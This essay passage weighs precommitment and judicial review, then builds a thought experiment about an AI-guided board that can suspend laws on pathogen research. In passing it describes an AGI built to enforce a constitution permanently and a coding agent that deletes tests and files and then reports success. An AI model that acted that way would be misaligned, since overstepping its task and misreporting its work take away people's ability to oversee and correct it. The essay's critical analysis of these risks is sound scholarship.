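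1. People who live together and disagree need a common procedure for making decisions.
2. One procedure may be more likely than another to produce correct decisions, even if everyone involved is sane and well-meaning. Kis calls this difference "epistemic asymmetry".
3. People who disagree about particular decisions can still compare procedures, by asking how well informed the decision-makers are and what incentives they have.
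4. If one procedure is better at treating every citizen as an equal, a people that binds itself to it becomes more self-governing.
5. Those who decide need no mandatory instructions, provided the people can correct them afterwards.

The third step has to replace cognitive asymmetry, and Kis first tests it by comparing parliaments with referendums. An argument by the Marquis de Condorcet seems to favour referendums. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question and each independently has a 55% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 voters more than 99% of the time. But if each voter has only a 45% chance, a majority of the 101 will be right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

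Kis argues that the voters' chances get worse as their number grows. In an electorate of millions, one vote almost never decides anything, so it isn't worth anyone's while to study the question. Voters' errors need not cancel out, because many voters make the same ones, such as underestimating what public services cost when they don't see all the taxes that pay for them. Members of parliament have staff and time, and their votes count for more. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, makes a similar point against Waldron and adds that voters choose anonymously and never have to give reasons.

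This part of the reply is strong because Waldron also prefers elected legislatures to government by referendum. Members of parliament, like judges, aren't bound by instructions from voters. If self-government requires such instructions, it rules out parliaments as well. Rousseau accepted that conclusion, but Waldron doesn't.

Kis then applies the same reasoning to courts. Members of parliament who want to be re-elected have a reason to go along with voters they know to be misinformed. Even a decent politician may do so to keep a worse party out. This does more harm when someone loses a basic right than when the result is a wasteful subsidy. Judges don't face that pressure. A single person can bring a case before them, however weak her group is politically, and the parties have to argue in much more detail than politicians do. So Kis expects a parliament subject to judicial review to violate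 people's equal standing less often than a parliament on its own.

Voters can't dismiss the judges, so Kis has to find other ways of controlling them. In his final sections he accepts several:

- Elected officials appoint the judges.
- Judges can act only when someone brings a complaint, and only against a law that already exists.
- A broad and lasting coalition can amend the constitution. Kis thinks this should be difficult, but never so difficult as to be impossible.
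- An ordinary majority can pass a revised version of a law that the court has struck down, and keep doing so until one side persuades the other or enough people support an amendment.

### Where the reply is weakest

Kis admits that whether courts make better decisions about rights is an empirical question, which someone would have to test across many democracies over a long period. He gives reasons to expect that they do, but no data. The test would be hard to run because researchers would first have to say which decisions were correct, and that is what people disagree about.

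His third step is supposed to avoid this difficulty by looking at the procedure instead. But Waldron argues that people also disagree about how to reason about rights. The Australian review lists some of the views Waldron has in mind. Some people think that those with a stake in a question decide it most responsibly, others want the wisdom of a scholar, and others believe that academic reasoning distorts the issue. Kis counts a judge's independence from voters as an advantage, but someone who thinks that judges know little about ordinary lives could count it as a defect. Such doubts apply much less to Kis's comparison of a busy voter with a full-time legislator.

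That doesn't show that Waldron is right. Eisgruber points out that majority rule is itself a controversial idea of what equal respect requires, so disagreement gives us no reason to adopt it by default. A country has to choose some procedure, and Kis's evidence about incentives offers at least some guidance.

Another problem is that Kis's argument hardly depends on anyone having given an order. Suppose two countries have courts that decide equally well and are equally open to correction, but the people voted for one court and a foreign army imposed the other. On Kis's argument, both courts have much the same justification. As in the test with the two patients, permission that makes no difference can't be what justifies the override. The justification is the court's better judgement, together with the people's present power to correct it. Kis may well have shown that judicial review is compatible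 with self-government, but the arrangement he defends no longer depends on advance permission, as a Ulysses contract must.

### Voters who never signed

Even if the founders gave permission, most of the people their constitution binds today weren't there to give theirs. Thomas Jefferson made this objection in a 1789 letter to James Madison, writing that "the earth belongs always to the living generation". He thought a generation could bind itself, but that enforcing its constitution beyond that generation was "an act of force, and not of right". Using mortality tables, he set the limit at nineteen years.

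The voters who agreed to a constitution can soon become a minority of the electorate. Suppose 68% of the electorate ratifies a constitution, and each year new voters replace the 2% of the electorate who die or leave. Suppose also that the departing voters are a cross-section of the electorate, that nobody asks the newcomers to agree, and that nobody who agreed changes their mind. After n years, the share of the electorate that agreed is 68% × 0.98ⁿ, which falls below half in the sixteenth year.

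In reality, most people who die are old and most newcomers are young, so the original voters would disappear faster. The last column assumes that only original voters leave and that supporters and opponents leave at the same rate.

| Years after ratification | Share who agreed, if a cross-section leaves | Share who agreed, if only original voters leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 68% | 68% |
| 12 | 53% | 52% |
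| 30 | 37% | 27% |
| 50 | 25% | 0% |

The starting figure also assumes that everyone votes. If only 60% of the electorate turns out and 68% of them vote yes, just 41% of the electorate has agreed on the first day. Even with full turnout, 32% never agreed. A majority of founders signs for everyone who voted no, whereas Anna's sister can't sign a directive for Anna. Jefferson's objection to the dead binding the living therefore applies partly to the living binding each other, and his nineteen-year limit wouldn't prevent that.

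One reply is that later citizens consent to a constitution by leaving it alone. But if an amendment needs the support of two thirds of voters and 60% want one, the constitution stays as it is against the wishes of the majority. Its survival would be better evidence of consent if it were easier to amend, but then it would also bind later citizens less.

Another reply, from Ronald Dworkin, is that a genuine member of a political community shares in its acts even if she voted against them, as a player shares in her team's defeat. This is partly right, since citizens do inherit their country's debts. But people can share the consequences of a decision they never authorised. A player who joins the team this year may feel ashamed of an old defeat, but she didn't choose the tactics. On any view of personal identity over time, Anna in May is also much closer to Anna in April than a voter born in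 2008 is to a delegate who died two centuries earlier.

Rothwell accepts that constitutions constrain people who never chose them, but she doesn't see this as an objection, because people have many commitments they didn't choose. She also thinks that whether a constitution is democratic has no bearing on whether it commits them. She may be right that citizens can owe something to a constitution they inherited. But an unchosen commitment can't be an advance permission, so defending constitutions her way, like Kis's, means giving up the comparison with Ulysses.

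### What real devices bind, and how to undo them

In *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of his 2000 book, Elster lists ways people restrict their own choices, such as removing an option, making it harder or more expensive to choose, or making it available only after a delay. Political devices restrict choices in the same ways, and they differ most in what it takes to undo them.

| Device | What it prevents | Who decides in the meantime | How to undo it |
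| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory second vote | Restricting a right in haste | The same parliament | Wait, then vote again |
| Entrenched right (Canada) | Ordinary laws that violate the right | Judges | Amend the constitution; for some rights, a legislature can override for five years at a time |
| Unamendable clause (Germany) | Amendments that abolish democracy, federalism or the protection of human dignity | Judges | Replace the whole constitution |
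| Independent central bank (UK) | Ministers setting interest rates | A committee of the bank | Pass an ordinary Act of Parliament |
| Independent central bank (eurozone) | National governments setting interest rates | The bank's governing council | Change a treaty, with every EU state agreeing |

Canada's amendment rule gives a small minority a lot of power. An amendment needs seven of the ten provinces, so any four can block it, including the four Atlantic provinces, which have less than a tenth of the population. The five-year override is closer to what Kis wants, because a legislature can openly disagree with the judges but has to renew its decision, usually after an election. But it also lets a determined majority get around the right, which entrenchment was supposed to prevent.

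Cognitive asymmetry is most plausible in Germany's case. The drafters of its 1949 constitution had seen a democracy destroy itself, so like Anna they were writing after an episode. González-Ricoy notes that the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman would like his own country to entrench basic rights as Germany does, although Ackerman's account of American history traces their authority to the people's will. The German episode explains the drafters' fears, but it doesn't show that every later majority that wanted to change a protected principle would be in the same state as the voters of 1933. German citizens also never voted on the constitution, since the state parliaments ratified it. An unamendable clause constrains later voters the most, and Kis's requirement that a lasting coalition must be able to prevail seems to rule it out, unless replacing the whole constitution counts as prevailing.

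Central banks deal with a more specific temptation, which the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed in 1977. Suppose a government promises 2% inflation, and workers accept pay rises of 2% because they believe it. With an election coming, the government can cut interest rates and let inflation rise to 5%. Wages now buy less, so labour is cheaper for firms, which hire more people. The next year workers expect 5% inflation and ask for matching pay rises, so the extra jobs disappear while inflation stays at 5%. Like Strotz's consumer, the government no longer wants to follow its own plan, though it is neither panicking nor confused. If workers see this coming, they won't believe the promise, so the government gains by handing control of interest rates to someone who isn't standing for election.

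In 1997 Britain gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, while the government kept the power to set the inflation target, currently 2%. This arrangement answers Waldron's second objection better than a bill of rights does, because anyone can check whether inflation is near 2%, whereas people can disagree about whether a punishment is cruel. But it doesn't answer the objection completely. If inflation reaches 8%, the bank has to decide how fast to bring it down. A faster fall may put more people out of work, and the target doesn't specify how many lost jobs are acceptable.

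Later voters also have less to complain about than under an entrenched constitution. In extreme economic circumstances the Treasury can give the bank instructions for up to three months, and Parliament can end the bank's independence with an ordinary Act. The main deterrent is that a government would have to do this in public, and lenders who expected higher inflation would charge it more to borrow.

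## Authorising an AI-guided institution to override later majorities

Judges and central bankers are people, so later voters can read their reasons, argue with them and eventually replace them. Voters could instead give the power to overrule later majorities to an AI-guided institution, a public body whose binding decisions rest mainly on an AI system's assessments. It would not face elections and might judge some technical questions better than any committee, but the voters it overruled might be unable to tell whether it was right.

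### Proposals that come close

No published proposal seems to set out exactly this arrangement, though some writers have described parts of it. The case below is therefore a thought experiment.

The nearest mechanism is in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay in which the philosopher William MacAskill summarises an argument by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work that people can. MacAskill imagines that one power dominates the world and wants to keep some constitution in force indefinitely. That power would:

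1. train an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal
2. give the AGI the means to enforce it, for example by making every military and police robot obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes
3. store copies of the AGI in several places, in case someone destroys one
4. reload the original to check that later systems still keep to its goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. He is explaining how values could persist, not recommending it. In his example, no citizens vote, the constitution can cover anything, and there is no way out of the arrangement.

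In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) suggested that an AI guardian might be humanity's best path forward. According to a LessWrong discussion of the article, the guardian would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would therefore defer to the majority of the day, which the institution in this thought experiment is meant to resist. Green House's *Guardians of the Future* proposes giving people the power to resist. Guardians chosen by lottery, as jurors are, could veto laws likely to do substantial harm to future society.

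When an AI-guided institution can override later majorities, the AI system has the crew's job of keeping the voters bound. Calls for a "Ulysses pact" on AI address a different problem. *Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI* compares AI to the Sirens' song and asks how people can restrain themselves while they develop it. In *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026), the AI system is more like Odysseus. Chang wants such systems to accept corrections to their values, but to refuse a correction from someone whose judgement the situation has predictably captured.

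### A board for dangerous pathogens

Suppose that in 2028 a virus escapes from a laboratory abroad and kills several thousand people. One country already requires a licence for any experiment likely to make a dangerous virus more contagious or deadlier, and allows such work only in a few high-security laboratories. In 2030 its voters create a Biosafety Board. An AI system assesses every new law on the subject, and if it finds that a law makes a disastrous escape much more likely, the Board must suspend it.

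For twelve years the Board has no reason to act. In 2042 the government holds a referendum on letting ordinary university laboratories do this work without a licence. Supporters say the strict rules have driven researchers abroad and slowed vaccine development. After a year of public argument, 56% of those who vote say yes. The AI system judges the new law dangerous, and the Board suspends it.

Whether the Board should have that power depends on what the voters approved in 2030. Its domain should be a closed list of safeguards: the licences, the high-security laboratories, the inspections and the duty to report accidents. A domain such as "anything that affects the risk of a pandemic" would be far too wide, since school budgets and air travel affect that risk too. The Board may suspend a law that loosens one of the listed safeguards, which leaves the older law in force, but it can't write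 rules, close a laboratory or block a stricter law.

To be ratified, the Board should need the support of at least half of everyone entitled to vote, because a majority of those who turn out may be a minority of the electorate. Not voting would then have the same effect as voting no. Voters should also have to approve the Board twice, eighteen months apart, because a single vote soon after an outbreak might only reflect fear. Suppose both votes pass with 80% turnout and 65% in favour, which is 52% of the electorate.

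The trigger combines a fact about the text with an estimate of risk. A law must loosen a listed safeguard, and the AI system must estimate that it at least triples the yearly chance of an escape that kills a million people. In 2042 the system puts that chance at 1 in 2,000 under the old law and 1 in 500 under the new one, so the new law meets the condition. (These figures are invented.)

A court can check whether the law loosens a safeguard, but checking the estimate is harder. A second AI system from another developer could make its own estimate without seeing the first, and the new law would take effect unless both estimates exceeded the threshold. As with the two doctors who assess Anna, this helps only if their errors are independent, and systems trained on the same scientific papers may share mistakes. So thirty citizens chosen by lottery should spend two weeks questioning scientists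 and the people who run the systems. They can cancel a suspension by a two-thirds vote, but they can't order one.

Each suspension lasts two years, and the Board can renew it once after a fresh estimate, so no law is suspended for more than four years. The Board also needs an end date. MacAskill's companion essay, *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a period such as twenty years unless someone reauthorises them, and adds that temporary terms can make an institution easier to set up. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite network, began under interim agreements, which helped to bring in countries other than the United States. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, describes a historical society's AI archivist that would be retired after three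 years unless the society's board voted to keep it. A three-year term would let any government that disliked the Biosafety Board wait for it to lapse, so eighteen years, just inside Jefferson's limit, seems better.

Voters also need to be able to lift a suspension or abolish the Board before then. Half of the electorate, the same share that created the Board, can do either at any time. Turnout in 2042 is 70%, so 56% of those voting make up only 39% of the electorate, and the suspension stands.

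This exit works only if people, rather than machines, carry out the Board's decisions. A suspension works because judges, inspectors and licensing clerks don't apply the new law, and they can start applying it the day after voters abolish the Board. In MacAskill's example, robots enforce the constitution, so a vote against it would change nothing unless the robots obeyed the voters.

### What makes the expert boss?

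Suppose the AI system knows more about laboratory escapes than anyone in the country. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, David Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which those are, but he denies that their knowledge gives them any authority over everyone else. Similarly, a financial adviser who knows more about investing than her client may not sell his shares without his permission.

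Estlund calls the mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he puts his question to the expert: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" One of the arrangements they discussed was a panel of economists with a power to review decisions, which is not far from the Biosafety Board. Estlund's argument runs roughly as follows:

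1. Some people know better than others which laws would be good.
2. To have authority over others, they need a justification that is acceptable to all qualified points of view.
3. Some qualified people could doubt any claim about who the experts are.
4. So being an expert doesn't justify having authority, even if the expert is right.

Estlund uses "qualified" roughly as other philosophers use "reasonable". He excludes crazy or vicious points of view, but the rest can still disagree widely. A virologist, for instance, might doubt the Board's figure of 1 in 500 because disastrous escapes are so rare that the system has had almost none to learn from. She might also distrust the company that chose the system's training material. She is neither crazy nor vicious, so on Estlund's view the Board can't claim authority over her on the ground that it knows best, even if 1 in 500 is exactly right.

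Caplan disagreed, writing in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought that Estlund's test of general acceptability came close to a circular defence of democracy. Estlund had conceded in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people too, and that some bosses are legitimate.

The charge of circularity has some merit, because whoever decides which points of view are qualified can pick the ones that favour voting. But it gives the Board little support, because even if majority rule fails Estlund's test, nobody has yet explained why accurate estimates should entitle anyone to suspend a law.

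Other critics of rule by experts reach a similar conclusion while relying less on that test. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's review, *Estlund on Epistocracy*, finds that Estlund's argument doesn't defeat every case for giving experts more power. Its more modest reason for caution is that the available options may depend on who is deciding. For example, laboratories might report their accidents frankly to an elected regulator but hide them from an AI system that can keep their work illegal for four years. Even if the AI system were the better judge, it would then have worse information and fewer ways to prevent an escape.

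Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* starts from the idea that we follow experts to make up for what we can't work out ourselves. Following an expert doesn't serve that purpose if doing so reliably is no easier than judging the question directly. Even where following experts does help, different citizens may have reason to follow different ones. One may have good grounds to trust the national academy of sciences and another to trust an AI system with a long record, but those grounds don't make either one an authority for the whole country.

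### Whether the earlier vote supplies the authority

Estlund observes that most people have never consented to the government that rules them, which is why expertise has looked like a tempting substitute for consent. In the pathogen case, many people did vote to authorise the Board. If someone asks what gives the Board its authority, its defenders can point to that vote.

That answer has some weight. Most people would object much more to an identical Board installed by a foreign power, so the vote must add something that good judgement and an exit do not.

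But the voters who approved the Board were only 52% of the electorate. By the arithmetic used for constitutions, they make up about 41% of it twelve years later, even if none of them has changed their mind. The Board's authority over everyone else has to come from the ordinary principle that a vote binds the people who lost it and the people who were too young to take part. The same principle gives the vote of 2042 its authority. If the voters of 2030 could bind a woman who was then seventeen, it is hard to see why the voters of 2042, who include her, can't release her.

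So the Board's defenders need a reason for preferring the earlier vote. Odysseus's crew had one, because he was enchanted when he gave the later order. In politics, the size of the majority is a better reason, because citing it doesn't imply that anybody has lost their reason. The Board twice won the support of more than half of the electorate, while the new law won 39%. A rule that requires half of the electorate to undo what half of the electorate did also treats the two groups of voters alike.

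On this account, half of the electorate can always lift a suspension, so the AI system decides only which laws need a larger majority. That gives the Board less power than it first appeared to have, but still a great deal. On a turnout of 70%, lifting the suspension would take 71% of the votes, and not voting has the same effect as voting to keep it. The earlier vote helps to explain why somebody may apply the higher threshold, but it doesn't show that an AI system's estimate is a good enough reason to apply it to this law.

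### The case for the Board

The Board does at least act on an order that citizens gave, on one subject, and they can take the order back. This sets it apart from the institutions that Gregory and Maheshwari criticise in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argue that protecting the far future from present voters would require five things:

- institutions that nobody can dissolve
- decisions that nobody can reverse
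- authority for experts
- insulation from popular pressure
- priority for future people over present ones.

They think a country that adopted all five could keep holding elections but would no longer be a democracy. One of their examples is a constitutional amendment that would require a 90% majority to change AI safety protocols.

The Biosafety Board avoids most of this. It lapses after eighteen years, no suspension lasts more than four, and it protects people who are already alive. But it does give authority to an expert system and shield that system from popular pressure for a time. A commenter on the post argues that long-term policies can be worth having even if an ordinary majority can change them. Gregory and Maheshwari accept that democracies already live with supreme courts and central banks, but warn that if such bodies multiply, voters will have nothing left to decide. This is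 a fair worry about the Board, because the argument for creating it would also support boards for nuclear power, chemicals and AI itself. A country that wanted such a board would have to limit how many it created.

Defenders can also point out that an escaped virus can't be recalled, whereas if the Board's suspension is a mistake, the country loses four years of research and voters can then allow it to resume. By the system's estimate, four years under the new law would add 0.6 percentage points to the chance of an escape that kills a million people, or about 6,000 deaths on average.

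That comparison isn't quite fair, because people who die for lack of a vaccine don't come back either. If the lost research would have saved more than 6,000 lives on average, the suspension does more harm than good even though the system's estimate is correct. The trigger counts only the risk of an escape. One could tell the system to count the benefits of research as well, but then it would be deciding how to balance those benefits against the risk, which is much more than the voters asked of it in their list of safeguards.

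### The case against the Board

A doctor who admits Anna under a capacity-sensitive directive must first find that she can't weigh the risks. There is no agreed test of that kind for an electorate, and the Board's trigger depends on the law, not on the state of the voters. Parliament passed this law after a year of public argument, but the Board suspends it just as it would if parliament had passed it in a panic. In the terms used for psychiatric directives, the override is capacity-insensitive, so it needs the harder kind of defence.

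The voters of 2030 could have let the Board override a law only if there were signs of panic, such as parliament passing it within ninety days of an outbreak and without public hearings. This would make the override easier to justify, but it would also make the Board irrelevant in 2042, and an automatic delay deals with haste just as well. It would be worse to treat the wish to loosen the safeguards as proof that voters can't reason clearly, because the new law's supporters might have excellent evidence that modern laboratories are safer, and that evidence wouldn't count.

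The Board also binds people who never wanted it, including the 35% who voted against it. Its defenders can reply that every law does this. A virus that escapes from one laboratory can kill people who had no say in the experiment, so the state may restrict researchers whether they agree or not. This is a good reply, but it relies on preventing harm to others, so it would justify the safeguards even if nobody had voted to bind themselves. A Ulysses contract is defended on the grounds that the person under restraint requested it in advance.

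Finally, the country will never be able to look back, as Anna can, and say whether the Board was right. Suppose the suspension ends in 2046 without a disaster. If the system's estimates are correct, the country had a 99.8% chance of getting through those four years safely under the old law and would have had a 99.2% chance under the new one, so it would almost certainly have avoided disaster either way. Even a hundred years without a disaster would be weak evidence, because the chances of that are about 95% under the old law and 82% under the new one. Citizens might still come to approve of the suspension, but mostly because of estimates they couldn't check.

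### Whether an AI system can be an obedient crew

Like Odysseus, the voters of 2030 can try to give a mandatory instruction, but the more exact it is, the sooner it will go out of date. By 2042 the riskiest part of the work may happen in automated facilities that the list doesn't mention. A law that deregulates those facilities doesn't loosen any listed safeguard, so the Board has to let it through, however dangerous it is.

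A broad instruction would last longer. If voters told the system to suspend any law that leaves the country seriously less safe from pandemics, it could take account of new methods. But it would have to decide how much danger is serious and how many lives faster research might save. Waldron objected to judges making decisions of this kind when they apply a bill of rights. When an AI system makes them, citizens may also be unable to follow how it did so.

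*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers why a sophisticated AI process shouldn't replace voting, and some of its reasons also apply here. Legitimacy depends on informed consent, so the rules for transferring power must be clear to everyone. Citizens should also share control equally and know what to expect from those who govern them. The paper considers the reply that people also give self-serving reasons, and answers that deceiving oneself is intuitively different from generating a probable response to an input.

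That difference may not matter much to someone whose law the Board has suspended, and a judge's published reasons may not be her real ones either. Thousands of lawyers can spot a bad argument in a judgment, but the practical problem is that very few people could tell if a figure of 1 in 500 should have been 1 in 1,500. At 1 in 1,500, the new law would fall below the threshold for suspension and take effect at once.

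The wax has no equivalent either. Odysseus's men could do their job without hearing the Sirens, but the AI system has to read the arguments for the law to assess it, and the firms that would profit from the law will write many of those arguments. If the firms can get hold of a similar system, they can test thousands of submissions on it and send the one that lowers its estimate most.

Voters also can't assume that an AI system will stay within a narrow domain just because its charter requires it. Chang gives the invented but realistic example of a coding agent whose only instruction is to clean up a code repository. It deletes the tests, rewrites the documentation, removes inconvenient files and reports success. An AI system can do far more than the people instructing it intended, which is a reason to give the Board's system as little scope as possible. It could read bills and evidence and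 return an estimate, with no internet access and no power to send messages or give orders. These limits would make it safer, though it could still mislead people through what it writes.

Another problem is that the model voters approved in 2030 will be obsolete long before 2042. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a similar difficulty, in which an AI system guaranteed not to help its government trample on other countries might still help to build a successor that will. One solution is to make each system refuse to develop a successor that doesn't keep the guarantee. But the paper notes that steering behaviour reliably across many generations is presumably harder than steering one system, which is already difficult. It would also mean deliberately preventing people from changing a system's goals, an ability that helps them to avoid accidents. The same method could also lock in bad principles.

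MacAskill's version keeps the original model to check its successors. That might work for a constitution, but a model from 2030 would have no information about the biology of the following twelve years. The country would have to choose between the model voters approved, which couldn't interpret the new law, and a newer one that could but that no voter had approved. A partial remedy is to run both models on the same hundred past bills, publish every disagreement, and let elected officials decide whether to accept the replacement. This is reasonable, but it would let the people in office in 2042 help choose the model that is supposed to restrain them.

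AI could also influence the votes the arrangement depends on. The LessWrong discussion of the AI guardian points out that whether people object to something depends partly on how someone presents it. An AI system could divide an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces, or people could come to trust it so much that they stopped objecting to anything. Experiments have shown that conversations with chatbots can shift people's political views.

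AI persuasion could affect both votes. If biotechnology firms used persuasive AI systems in 2042, they might have partly created the majority for the new law, which would be this example's closest parallel to the Sirens' song. But the developer that hoped to run the Board could have done the same in 2030, so AI persuasion gives no general reason to prefer the earlier vote. It is more damaging to that vote, because the Board's authority depends on it. Keeping the Board and its suppliers out of both campaigns would help a little, but others could still use the same tools.

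### Weaker designs

Many of these difficulties arise because the Board can block a law that most voters want. Three weaker designs would protect the same safeguards without giving an AI system that power.

The simplest option is a one-year delay before any law that loosens a listed safeguard takes effect, much as a holding period would have delayed Anna's discharge. Nobody has to estimate any risk, because a court can tell from the text whether the delay applies. But the delay would hold up harmless laws as long as dangerous ones, and people may let the year pass without reconsidering the question.

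A compulsory second vote makes voters return to the question, because the new law takes effect only if a majority approves it again after the year is over. In 2042 this would show whether the 56% was a settled view or a passing one. But referendums cost money, and voters would soon stop paying attention if every small change to the inspection rules required two.

The third design is a published AI objection. The system publishes its estimate and reasons, and the government must answer in public before the law takes effect, but the system has no further power. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) supports this kind of limited role. It reviews projects that used large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to summarise public opinion, find points of agreement, predict how individuals would vote or moderate discussions. It concludes that LLMs should be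 kept well away from formal democratic decisions but could strengthen the informal public debate around them. A published objection still carries some risk, because a very persuasive system could sway voters without any formal power. Scientists who disagree with the objection should be able to publish their reply in the same place.

| Design | When the 2042 law takes effect | Cost of a false alarm by the AI system |
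| --- | --- | --- |
| Biosafety Board | By 2046, or sooner if half of the electorate lifts the suspension | Up to four years of lost research |
| Delay | 2043 | None, since no AI system is involved |
| Compulsory second vote | 2043, if a majority approves it again | None, since no AI system is involved |
| Published AI objection | 2042, after the government has replied | Some needless public worry |

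These designs also work well together. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sets out levels at which an authority such as an AI company can hand over decisions to a democratic process. At one of the higher levels, the authority commits in advance to a binding process that starts automatically whenever a stated condition arises within a stated domain. The pathogen case could use the same device. If the AI system objected to a law, the law would be delayed for a year and then put to a second vote, which an ordinary majority would decide. Laws it did not object to would take effect at once. Since the system might miss a dangerous law, a third of the members of parliament should be able to start the same process.

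In this version the AI system can only call a vote in which people reconsider a decision, so a mistake leads to a year's delay and an unnecessary referendum. It needs far less authority than the Board, because the last vote always decides the outcome. An obsolete list of safeguards is also less of a problem, since a system with such limited power can safely be given a broader domain.

The drawback is that a settled majority gets its law after one year instead of four. By the system's figures, the three extra years under the new law add 0.45 percentage points to the chance of a disastrous escape, which is about 1 in 220, or 4,500 deaths on average. Anyone who trusts those figures may reasonably think that a principle about who should decide doesn't justify this risk. But they would have a year before the second vote to convince the virologist and the rest of the 56%.
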